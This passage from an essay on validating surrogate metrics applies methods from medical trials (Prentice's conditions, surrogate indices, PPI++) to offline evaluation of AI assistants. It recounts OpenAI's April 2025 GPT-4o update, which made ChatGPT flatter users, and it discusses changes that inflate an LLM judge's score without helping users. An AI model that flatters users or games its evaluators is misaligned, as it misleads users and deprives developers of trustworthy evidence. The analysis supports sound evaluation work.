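Without a meta-analysis, doctors and patients can't check whether a surrogate is good. It may still be good, since there may be too few trials to pool, or the FDA may have seen unpublished data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* criticizes the FDA's table for giving no reasons for including a surrogate and no evidence that it works, even though companies use the table as a guide when they design trials. A surrogate can therefore become established because earlier companies used it. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) argues that surrogates are increasingly used in cancer, often beyond what regulators' own guidance allows.

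The FDA says it accepts unproven surrogates to get treatments for serious conditions to patients sooner. For someone with a fatal disease and no other treatment, waiting 13 years for survival data amounts to being refused the drug, and a drug that probably works may be a reasonable bet. Despite his findings, Wallach accepts the use of unproven surrogates for accelerated approval, as long as companies run the confirmatory trials. He objects to their use in traditional approval, where he expects the evidence to exist already.

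The FDA accepts pathological complete response as a basis for accelerated approval in breast cancer but requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. Buyse, Saad and colleagues call this position ambiguous, since no trial-level evidence supports the surrogate, but defensible in practice. It seems the right policy, though it depends heavily on the confirmatory trial. If a company delays that trial or never finishes it, patients are left with a drug supported only by a surrogate with an $R^2$ of about 0.03.

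Within a few years of CAST, according to the National Academies, cardiology researchers rarely used surrogates and normally ran large trials that measured what happened to patients. Researchers in other fields could not afford such trials and kept arguing for surrogates.

Once a regulator has approved a drug, health services and insurers decide whether to pay for it. Bujkiewicz and colleagues, writing as a task force of the international health economics society ISPOR, made recommendations for the agencies that advise on this decision. They rank the evidence for a surrogate in three levels. The weakest is biological plausibility, which is necessary but never sufficient. Next is an association between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients. The strongest is an association, across randomised trials, between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the outcome. By this ranking,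 the drugs in CAST had evidence only at the two lower levels.

The task force recommends that anyone who relies on a surrogate should:

- state exactly which outcome it replaces, for which patients and which treatment;
- search the literature systematically for evidence, and justify any use of trials from another setting;
- estimate both the individual-level and the trial-level association, preferably from the records of individual patients;
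- carry the uncertainty through to the final decision, for example by calculating how weak the relationship would have to be to reverse it.

It also suggests that health services pay for some drugs provisionally while companies collect more data. *Informed decision-making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) similarly favours conditional approval, with a new decision once a trial has measured the final outcome.

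Bujkiewicz and colleagues found that, in practice, few assessments of new drugs had used trial-level evidence in their economic models, mostly because the necessary trials did not exist or had not run for long enough. Agencies also disagree about how strong the evidence must be. Germany's agency sets a minimum correlation, while guidance for England's says that a fixed minimum may be unnecessary and that analysts should focus on the prediction and its margin of error. The English approach makes more sense statistically, because a surrogate with a moderate correlation can still support a drug that has a very large effect on it. But a fixed minimum is harder to evade, which matters when the analyst works for the drug's manufacturer.

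All of these methods, including any version for AI assistants, depend on trials that measured the true outcome. CAST's investigators counted deaths, and the breast cancer researchers followed patients long enough to learn who relapsed. Without such trials, there is no $\beta_i$ to compare with $\alpha_i$, so neither the trial-level $R^2$ nor the threshold effect can be calculated. Some rare diseases have no such trials, and for these Bujkiewicz and colleagues can recommend only biological reasoning, expert opinion and an effort to collect better data. Before CAST began, the case for suppressing extra heartbeats had stronger support than this, because the beats did predict sudden death.

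## Applying surrogate validation to AI assistants

Medical researchers may have only about a dozen trials with which to check a surrogate, but technology companies have far more experiments to draw on. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that online platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 a year.

### Product changes as trials

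Each part of the medical method has a counterpart for an assistant.

| Medicine | AI assistant |
|---|---|
| A trial of a new treatment | A product change, such as a new model or a revised system prompt |
| The surrogate endpoint | The score on an offline test, which the company runs on stored requests without involving users |
| The true outcome | Something that happens to users later, such as whether they still subscribe |
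| Effect on the surrogate, $\alpha_i$ | How much change $i$ raises the offline score |
| Effect on the true outcome, $\beta_i$ | How much change $i$ improves the later outcome in an A/B test |

A company that has recorded $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ for many past changes can check whether $\alpha_i$ predicts $\beta_i$. If it does, the company can release some new changes based on the offline score alone.

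A company can also use what users do in the first days of an A/B test as a surrogate for what they will do a year later. Economists have a method for this second case, and its assumptions are easier to see.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. They use two sets of data. An experiment records who got the treatment and what happened soon afterwards, but ended too early to record the long-term outcome $Y$. Older records contain the same short-term measurements $S$ and the long-term outcome, but no treatment. The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome, in the older records, of people with given short-term results and background characteristics $X$:

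$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

The researcher calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages of the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose a company's old records show that, other things being equal, users who gave a thumbs-up were 10 percentage points more likely to be subscribers a year later, and users who came back in the second week were 40 points more likely. A new version raises the share of users who give a thumbs-up by 5 points and lowers the share who come back by 2. Its effect on the index is 0.10 × 5 − 0.40 × 2 = −0.3 points, so the company should expect about three fewer subscribers per 1,000 users after a year. When two proxies conflict, weighting each by how strongly it predicts the outcome is better than letting a manager choose between them.

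The result equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: the treatment in the experiment was random, or as good as random given the background characteristics.
- Surrogacy: among people with the same short-term results and characteristics, the treatment says nothing more about the long-term outcome. This is Prentice's fourth condition, applied to a whole set of measurements.
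- Comparability: the short-term results predict the long-term outcome equally well in the older records and in the experiment.

Random assignment ensures that the first assumption holds. The two data sets are not enough to test the other two assumptions, because neither data set includes both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

Athey and colleagues use advertising to illustrate the danger. In old data on informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index based on clicks would predict sales that don't happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index reduces the error, because clickbait gets people to click more easily than it keeps them on the site.

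More short-term measurements do not fix every problem. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, a 2024 paper on the method, points out that surrogacy can fail even if the treatment's whole effect passes through the short-term results. People with a lot of free time may use an assistant heavily this week and still be subscribed next year. The index then overstates how much heavy use keeps people subscribed, because free time explains part of the link. A version that raises use without giving anyone more free time will retain fewer subscribers than the index predicts, and retention could even fall while the index rises.

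Athey and colleagues tested their method on a California job-training programme with experiments in four places. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and the treatment assignments from the other three, then tried to recover Riverside's long-term effect from the remaining data. Using six quarters of data on work, earnings and benefits, they came close to the effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller. They suggest building a library of indices that have passed such tests for particular kinds of programme. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes another success, in which estimates from an index were indistinguishable after the first month from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue.

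### Failures too small to notice

Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, compared seven methods on simulated experiments where the true effect was known. With 10,000 users, the surrogate index's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time when surrogacy held. This fell to 68% when a fifth of the treatment's effect bypassed the surrogate, to 2% when two fifths did, and to zero when three fifths did.

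Prediction-powered inference methods were much more reliable. They predict the outcome for everyone, then use the outcomes that have already arrived to correct the predictions, much as the residual audit in Causal Judge Evaluation used labels on new replies. The main version, PPI++, stayed at 95% or slightly above however much of the effect bypassed the surrogate. But in a simulation where users joined over four weeks and each outcome took two weeks to arrive, PPI++ saved only about half a week, while a valid surrogate index was as precise after two and a half weeks as the complete outcomes were after six.

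Using the fast method, the index, and switching only when a test shows that its assumption has failed is risky, because the test can miss failures that make the index's intervals unreliable. Chen examined a test that checks whether the two methods disagree by more than chance. With 10,000 users, if between 9% and 37% of the effect bypassed the surrogate, the intervals were unreliable but the test detected the failure less than half the time. With 100,000 users, the range was 3% to 16%. More data make the test more sensitive but also narrow the index's intervals around the wrong answer. In a real marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the index was about 25% off and its intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time, yet the test detected the failure in just 11% of repetitions.

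PPI++ has its own weakness, because the first outcomes to arrive come from the users who joined first. When the treatment's effect grew over the enrollment period, the PPI++ intervals contained the true effect only 57% of the time. Chen still recommends PPI++ as the main analysis, with the surrogate index as a secondary check, and this seems right whenever a company can wait for some real outcomes.

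### Four kinds of validity

An offline test involves no users, so it has no early user behaviour to build on. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a company can release a change on offline evidence alone, and distinguishes four claims that people make when they call a test valid.

| Level | What the claim means | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge scores individual replies as people would | Human labels on the same replies |
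| System | The test ranks different models as people would | Benchmark scores set against preferences |
| Unit | For each user, the score accounts for the whole effect of the change on the outcome | Score and outcome measured on the same user |
| Trial | Changes that raise the score also improve the outcome | Both effects, for many past changes |

Most validation of LLM judges looks at outputs or whole systems, but the decision to release a change depends on validity at the trial level. Unit-level validity is usually meaningless for an offline test, because the test scores replies to stored requests, while the outcomes come from users who never saw those replies.

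Even where researchers can check the unit level, it does not settle the trial level. Schultzberg proves this with a construction in which the score carries the whole effect of every change, but an extra point helps users under some changes and hurts them under others. Four equally likely changes are enough:

| Effect on the score | What each extra point does to the outcome | Effect on the outcome |
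|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Prentice's conditions hold within each of the four experiments, but a company that knows only that a new change raised the score by 2 still can't tell whether the change helps. A surrogate can also still predict the outcome when one of the conditions fails, as it did for the family of drugs whose constant direct harm broke Prentice's fourth condition.

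### Noise in the launch records

A company that plots its past changes will usually see a weaker relationship than the real one, because it has only estimates of both effects. Each offline test has a limited number of tasks and each A/B test a limited number of users. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the observed $R^2$ tends towards

$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = R^2 \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha)}{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha)+\text{noise}_\alpha} \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\beta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\beta)+\text{noise}_\beta}$$

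Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support assistant. The offline test measures whether its replies resolve a request correctly. The later outcome is whether the customer's problem stays resolved for seven days without a human taking over or the customer coming back. The true effects on the offline score have a variance of 4, and noise adds 1. The true effects on resolution have a variance of 0.09, and noise adds 0.09. Noise therefore reduces a true $R^2$ of 0.6 to an observed 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, and the company might discard a useful test.

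Subtracting the known noise from the observed variances removed most of the distortion in simulations with 200 past changes. But this correction can mislead when the records leave out low scores. Many companies have such records because they run an A/B test only after a change has passed an informal offline check. In one such case, the corrected $R^2$ was 1 when the true value was 0.6.

As in medical trials, if the estimated effects on the proxy and the true outcome come from the same people, they share some of their error, which can make a bad proxy look good. Sigerson and colleagues note that a company will still find strong relationships between the two "effects" after randomly reshuffling who was in which group, even though no real effect remains.

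Several large platforms subtract this shared error. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, found that this can make it harder for a company to tell which proxy is best. Suppose proxy A has a true covariance with the long-term outcome of 1.0 and a shared error of 1.0, and proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. The observed totals are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared error gives the correct figures but shrinks the gap to 0.2, while the random error from having few experiments stays the same. The company would then need sixteen times as many experiments to rank A above B as reliably as it could without the subtraction.

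In an archive of 262 experiments at the retailer Zalando, the proxies with the most shared error tended to be the better ones. The archive provided weaker evidence than its size suggests, since only about a tenth of the variation in measured long-term effects was real. Provenzano describes the problem as circular, because confirming a proxy requires the slow, noisy measurement that the proxy is supposed to replace.

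### Ship, test or kill

Once a company has estimated the relationship, it can use Schultzberg's rule to sort each new change by its offline result. The company ships the change if the risk that it fails to help users is at most some limit, such as 10%. It drops the change if the chance that it helps is at most 10%. Otherwise, it runs an A/B test.

In the support example, the average change raises the offline score by 0.5 points and resolution by 0.05 points. Assuming that effects follow a normal distribution, a change with an observed offline gain of $x$ points has a predicted effect on resolution of

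$$0.05 + 0.093\,(x - 0.5)$$

with a standard deviation of 0.216. For a gain of 1 point, the prediction is about 0.096, and the chance that the change does not help is still about 33%. The risk falls to 10% at a gain of 2.94 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect from medicine under another name. The company ships everything above that, kills everything below −3.02, and tests the rest.

The rule would ship 14% of changes and reject 6%. So even with an $R^2$ of 0.6, which is higher than that of many accepted surrogates in cancer research, the company would still need A/B tests for 80% of its changes. It could lower the threshold to 2.36 by halving the noise in its offline test.

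These figures assume that the company knows the true relationship. In simulations with a limit of 5%, a company that used 100 past changes to estimate its rule shipped changes that did not help 3.3% of the time on average, but one estimated rule in five exceeded the limit. With 400 past changes, one rule in seventeen did.

The rule also depends on the next change being of the same kind as the past ones. Suppose a company's prompt changes tend to lower both the score and the outcome, while its new models tend to raise both. The score might not predict the outcome within either group, yet the combined data would show a strong relationship. Schultzberg gives an example in which two groups each have an $R^2$ of zero, but the combined data have an $R^2$ of 0.81. A company therefore has to define its groups before it looks at the relationship, which leaves fewer past changes in each group.

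### A judge that treats two versions differently

Many offline tests use an LLM judge to compare two versions of an assistant. The judge's mistakes matter less if it has the same error rates for both versions. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good replies (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of bad ones (its specificity), whichever version wrote them. The old version gives good replies to 63% of requests and the new one to 65%, a real gain of 2 points. The judge passes 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55% of the old replies and 0.90 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 60.25% of the new ones. The measured gain is 1.7 points, which is smaller than the real gain but in the right direction.

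Now suppose the new version's writing style slightly lowers the share of its good replies that the judge passes, to 87%. The new pass rate becomes 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%, so the real gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Testing more requests would not correct this error and would make the company more confident in the wrong result.

A difference of 3 points in sensitivity is plausible, since some models rate their own writing more highly. People can measure it by labelling a sample of replies from each version, because labels from the old version alone would not reveal it.

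### Three comparisons with real experiments

Schultzberg applied the whole procedure to public data from Upworthy, a website that used A/B tests to choose between headlines. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After correction for noise, the $R^2$ was 0.023. The estimated threshold for shipping was a gain of 134 points on a scale that allows at most 100, so no change qualified to ship and every one went to an A/B test.

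The result was probably weak because the judge and the outcome measured different things. Noise would have reduced the $R^2$ by only about a third, which is too little to explain it. A headline that withholds the point of the story, for example, may get more clicks because it is less informative. So the result is poor evidence against LLM judges, but it does show the rule behaving safely when the score is useless.

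*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a much stronger relationship. It describes an AI system that proposes strategies for A/B tests. An independent LLM judge scored the strategies, and its overall scores correlated at 0.67 with the online results. Its scores for correctness alone correlated more strongly, at 0.74.

The most direct test comes from Meta, where Li, Nath and colleagues (*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, 2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours. To test a new version of Meta's assistant, they had it reply to 4,832 stored requests and scored its replies with the classifier. They then combined this raw score with other facts available before launch, including whether the new model was in a higher, lower or equal capability tier. After fixing the method, they checked its predictions against engagement over seven days in eight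 later experiments, which contained 113 comparisons between versions.

| Type of comparison | Method | Confident predictions | Correct | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier (78) | Raw score | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| Same tier (78) | Combined score | 42 | 25 | 0 |
| Different tiers (35) | Raw score | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| Different tiers (35) | Combined score | 33 | 33 | 0 |

In the remaining cases the A/B test found no significant difference. The combined score performs very well overall, but nearly all its advantage comes from comparisons between tiers, where the raw score almost always pointed in the wrong direction and adding information about the tier corrected it. For changes within a tier, the combined score's lead is small and could be due to chance. The relationship between score and outcome evidently differs between the two kinds of change, which is Schultzberg's reason for keeping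 them separate.

Li and colleagues use the score to choose which versions to A/B test, and base the launch decision on the test results. This is a sensible use of a proxy of this quality, because a wrong prediction leads to a wasted experiment or a missed opportunity but does not leave users with a worse assistant.

### Optimisation and hidden failures

A proxy that worked on past changes can stop working because people start to aim at it. Suppose a change can raise the offline score by making replies better or by making them more pleasing to the judge, and only the first helps users. Across past changes, the effect of better replies on the score had a variance of 3, and the effect of pleasing the judge had a variance of 1. The score's $R^2$ was 0.75, and a 4-point gain in the score corresponded to an average gain of 3 for users. Developers who are rewarded for high scores then find more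 ways to please the judge, and the variance of that effect rises to 9. The $R^2$ falls to 0.25, and the same 4-point gain now corresponds to an average gain of 1 for users.

Participants in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper called this "metric gaming". In one example, engagement with a platform on day 7 had predicted engagement on day 60. A team could raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but day-7 engagement would then no longer predict day-60 engagement.

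A company that ships its highest-scoring changes without testing them may not find out if such changes stop helping users. In the support example, the company runs A/B tests only for changes with offline results between −3.02 and 2.94 points. It ships changes above that range without measuring their effect on users. Schultzberg proves that the data from the remaining tests are compatible with any failure rate among the changes shipped untested.

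Partway through a simulation, very high scores began to predict worse outcomes. The rule continued to ship about 19 of every 150 changes, and 31% of those did not help users, though the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. A monitor that tracked the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

The company can solve this with random audits, in which it runs A/B tests on a random sample of the changes it was about to ship. Because the sample is random, it represents all the changes shipped under the rule. With 40% of these changes audited, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of changes. The company does not have to delay the release, since it can give the change to most users and keep a small group on the old version. But 40% is a high audit rate, and a lower one would take longer to reveal a failure.

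### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, shows that a proxy can fail even with an A/B test in place. OpenAI trains its models to give replies that score well on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It had found such feedback useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

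The A/B test then measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by a measure it had trained the model to increase, so success on that measure was weaker evidence than it would have been for a model trained without it. The offline tests did not compensate for this, because none that OpenAI used for launch decisions tracked flattery.

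The only warning came from the expert testers who had doubts. They were right to be concerned, but they mostly worried about tone and style and did not identify the problem as flattery. OpenAI launched the update over 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for flattery to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider an early trial with volunteers. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

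The last promise is the most important because it lets testers' qualitative doubts overrule favourable numbers. Whether this is a good rule in general depends on how often testers have such doubts about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI's account does not quantify. A company that recorded its testers' doubts could validate them like any other surrogate.

### What platforms know about long-run effects

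OpenAI's explanation suggests that a longer test might have caught the problem. Older platforms have some experience with this. Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities for a day and recorded what they agreed on. Most thought it rare for an effect to be good in the short run and bad in the long run. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The experts also found it hard to find a better surrogate than the simplest one, the short-run version of the outcome itself.

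But the exceptions include changes to content quality, which are the nearest parallel to flattery. In two such cases, an ordinary two-week test would have favoured the wrong decision. Facebook turned off some of its protections against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. YouTube ranked videos lower if it classed them as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

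The general finding that reversals are rare also rests on selective evidence. Companies usually stop an experiment early if the results look bad, and reserve long experiments for their most important changes. Few companies have published their results systematically.

The experts doubted that a surrogate index built from ordinary records could be free of bias, for the same reason as in the example of free time. But two organisations reported that decisions based on such an index usually matched those based on the long-term outcome. This is possible because an index that exaggerates every effect can still show which version is better. Most experts preferred to use long experiments to learn how short-term measures relate to the long-term outcome, but this method needs at least one experiment for every component of the index, and few companies have enough. The experts concluded that nothing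 can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are worth having as a check.

### Outcomes that are themselves proxies

In all this work, the "true" outcome is resolution, revenue, engagement or retention. A return visit is much more ambiguous than a death in CAST. If the sister opens the assistant again within six hours, she may want help answering a warm reply from her brother or repairing the damage after an angry one. If she never comes back, she may have got all she needed. Even in customer support, a customer who does not return within seven days may have given up.

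A surrogate validated against retention is validated for the company's purposes, but perhaps not for the user's. Sigerson and colleagues openly describe the platforms' targets as long-term business outcomes.

Still, a chain of partly checked proxies is arguably better than an unchecked one. The company has to release something, and if it ignores retention, it will rely on an offline score or a manager's impression, which are also proxies. Checking each link can reveal serious mistakes. Without A/B tests, Meta's researchers would not have known that their raw score was backwards for comparisons between tiers.

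How much the chain is worth depends on every link. Let $r_1$ be the correlation, across product changes, between effects on the offline score and effects on retention, and let $r_2$ be the correlation between effects on retention and effects on what users would later endorse. The correlation between the two ends of the chain must then lie in the range

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If both links have an $R^2$ of 0.6, the correlation is between 0.2 and 1, so the offline score is at least weakly useful. If both have an $R^2$ of 0.4, the correlation is between −0.2 and 1, and raising the score might make things worse for users overall. If $r_2$ is unknown, we can't tell whether the offline score is useful, even if the first link is perfect.

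None of these studies estimated $r_2$. To do so, a company would need evidence of what its users value that does not come from how much they use the product, and it would need that evidence for many product changes.

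## Inferring what users value from what they choose

Economists usually learn what people value by watching what they choose, an approach they call revealed preference. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to avoid basing the theory of demand on utility, which nobody could observe. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Technology companies reason the same way when they treat clicks, return visits and subscriptions as signs that people value a product.

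### From choices to a ranking

The method works only if people choose consistently. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, this means that a person who chooses X when Y is available never chooses Y over X from another set of options. Suppose an assistant offers the sister DRAFT or ASK, and she takes DRAFT. It then offers DRAFT, ASK and TIPS, a page of general advice on difficult letters. If she now takes ASK, she violates the axiom, because adding an option she didn't take has reversed her choice between the other two.

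The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits the axiom into two properties. Under property α, if a person chooses an option from a set, she also chooses it from any subset that contains it. Under property β, if she would accept either of two options from a set, then from any larger set that contains the first, she accepts both or neither.

These conditions are useful because of a theorem that Schenone (2023) calls foundational. A person's choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if some ranking of the options explains them, meaning that she always chooses an option that no other available option outranks. The ranking must be complete, so it compares every pair of options, and transitive, so if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. An economist can therefore test whether a person's choices are consistent and, if they are, infer her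 preferences from them.

An assistant's logs rarely contain everything the theorem requires, because they record what the user did but often not which alternatives she considered. For example, a user who types "write it for me" hasn't rejected the ASK option if she never considered that the assistant could ask questions.

The ranking also gives only an order. To estimate how much better one option is than another, economists have to add assumptions about how preferences produce choices. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) does this with votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where users compare two anonymous replies. It estimates that the value users get from the available models rose between July 2024 and July 2025 by 38% if people pick the best model for each request, and by 54% if they stay with one company. These increases are worth $37 and $53 per user per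 month, but the dollar figures depend on a survey estimate that the average American user got $98 of value a month in 2024.

Calling this increase a gain in welfare assumes that what people choose is better for them than what they reject. Some economists define a preference as only a pattern in someone's choices. On that definition, choices do reveal preferences, but satisfying them may not do the person any good. Others treat preferences as states of mind. This makes it more plausible that satisfying them benefits the person, but her choices are then only evidence of what she prefers.

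### The case for trusting choices

The best reason to trust choices is that they require giving something up. Someone who pays $20 a month for an assistant gives up whatever else the money would have bought, whereas praising it in a survey requires no sacrifice. This also makes choices hard to fake, since anyone trying to mislead an economist would have to keep buying things they didn't want.

People also know things about their lives that an evaluator doesn't. The sister knows whether her brother hates long messages and whether she has ten minutes or a whole evening. An evaluator who decides that ASK was better for her, although she keeps choosing DRAFT, is claiming to know her interests better than she does. Such claims have a poor track record, and a company that makes them about its customers has its own interests at stake.

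These arguments are strongest when informed people have to give something up to make a choice. Voting on LMArena takes almost no effort, and the voter never has to live with the consequences of the reply. Caoui found that voters strongly disliked tentative replies, although a good adviser sometimes has to be tentative. For requests for practical guidance, tone, readability and formatting accounted for over 40% of the estimated gain. Some of that portion is probably real, since a clear answer is worth more than a muddled one, but a vote doesn't show whether the voter chose a reply for its clarity or its charm.

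### Courtesy, duty and mistaken beliefs

The economist Amartya Sen spent decades criticising both the axioms and the premise about welfare. The encyclopedia gives two examples in this tradition. In the first, Erna, a dinner guest, can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and out of politeness she takes nothing. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices violate property α, though they are sensible. In the second, a visitor stays when a friend offers tea but goes home when the friend offers tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about his friend from the new option.

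Defenders reply that the axioms were never meant for cases in which the set of options changes what the chooser knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* expresses doubt that anyone can identify those cases without relying on principles much like the axioms themselves. This is a practical problem for assistants, because if one offers to help the sister decide whether to write at all, she may take the offer as a hint that she shouldn't.

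Sen also argued that people act from commitment, meaning that they choose something because they think it is right, even though they expect it to leave them worse off. The sister may apologise to her brother because she owes it to him, and feel wretched afterwards. An assistant that helped her apologise served her if the true objective is her actual preferences, but may not have if it is her felt well-being. We can't tell from her choice which account of the objective is correct.

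A choice can also rest on a false belief. She may take DRAFT because she thinks her brother won't notice that a machine wrote the message. She wanted a message he would take as hers, and she didn't get one. To infer what she wanted, an evaluator has to know what she believed as well as what she chose.

### Defaults and framing

People often choose differently when only the presentation changes. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that far more employees of an American company saved for retirement when the company enrolled them automatically, although anyone could join or leave under either system. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for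 wine, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

Suppose a company randomly preselects one of the two ways of helping. When it preselects DRAFT, 80% of users take DRAFT, and when it preselects ASK, 40% take DRAFT. The first figure alone would suggest that a clear majority prefers DRAFT, and the second that a clear majority prefers ASK. The company could average the two figures, but that assumes the default influences users equally in both directions.

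### Choosing more than one wants

Economists have measured self-control problems most carefully for social media. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random group of participants a bonus of $2.50 for each hour participants cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they let a random group set daily limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override it immediately.

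| Treatment | Period | Change in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Three weeks of payments | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Bonus | Next three weeks, unpaid | −19 minutes |
| Bonus | Three weeks after that, unpaid | −12 minutes |
| Limits | Twelve weeks | −22 minutes (16%) |

The bonus continued to have an effect after the payments stopped, which suggests that using these apps is partly a habit. The limits are harder to reconcile with revealed preference, because a person who always chose what she most wanted would pay nothing for a tool that only takes options away. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that actually restricted them and kept them to the end. On average, participants gave up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature.

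Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems people would use these apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day. The experiment directly supports 22 of those minutes. The rest comes from a model in which overuse today builds a habit that increases later use, and the model depends on assumptions such as linear demand. The participants were also volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the researchers used surveys to guide them in setting limits that matched their stated ideals. Reweighting the sample to resemble the country's population made the estimate larger.

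*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It estimates the loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across American users. But it also cites estimates that individual platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value to their American users, so people can use a platform too much and still be much better off with it. In the experiment, the bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly by improving concentration, but did not significantly change happiness or life satisfaction.

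On Monday a participant chose to limit her time on Instagram, but on Tuesday evening she would have chosen another half-hour of it. An economist who calls that half-hour a mistake is assuming that Monday's choice better reflects what the participant values. The assumption is reasonable, especially since many participants said they used their phones too much, but it can't be inferred from the two choices alone.

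### What engagement measures

Platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent longer on the site with this ranking than with posts in chronological order. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, checked whether people also wanted what it showed them. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

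Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Users spent more time with a feed whose political content they liked less. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the study captured only one moment. But it compared two feeds for the same person, so the differences can't be explained simply by angry people following angry accounts.

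Some kinds of engagement reflect users' values better than others. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model then labelled the values expressed in their feeds. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between each person's stated values and the values in different parts of the feed.

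| Behaviour or selection | Average correlation with the user's stated values |
|---|---|
| Posts from accounts the user follows | 0.30 |
| What the algorithm promotes among those posts | −0.15 |
| Posts the user reposts | 0.41 (Democrats), 0.28 (Republicans) |
| Posts the user likes | 0.25 (Democrats), 0.22 (Republicans) |
| Posts the user replies to | −0.07 (Democrats), 0.06 (Republicans) |

People often reply to posts to argue with them. Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users who argue with posts they dislike teach the algorithm to show them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally, and the engagement figures come from only 961 actions by 149 people. A repeat of the study found a slightly positive correlation between what the algorithm promoted and Republicans'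 values.

A company that evaluates an assistant must also decide what its logs show about what users value. A long conversation may mean that a user is absorbed, or that she is repeatedly correcting the assistant. Copying a reply into an email is more deliberate than typing another message, and probably better evidence that the reply was useful, though people copy bad drafts too.

### When more engagement means less benefit

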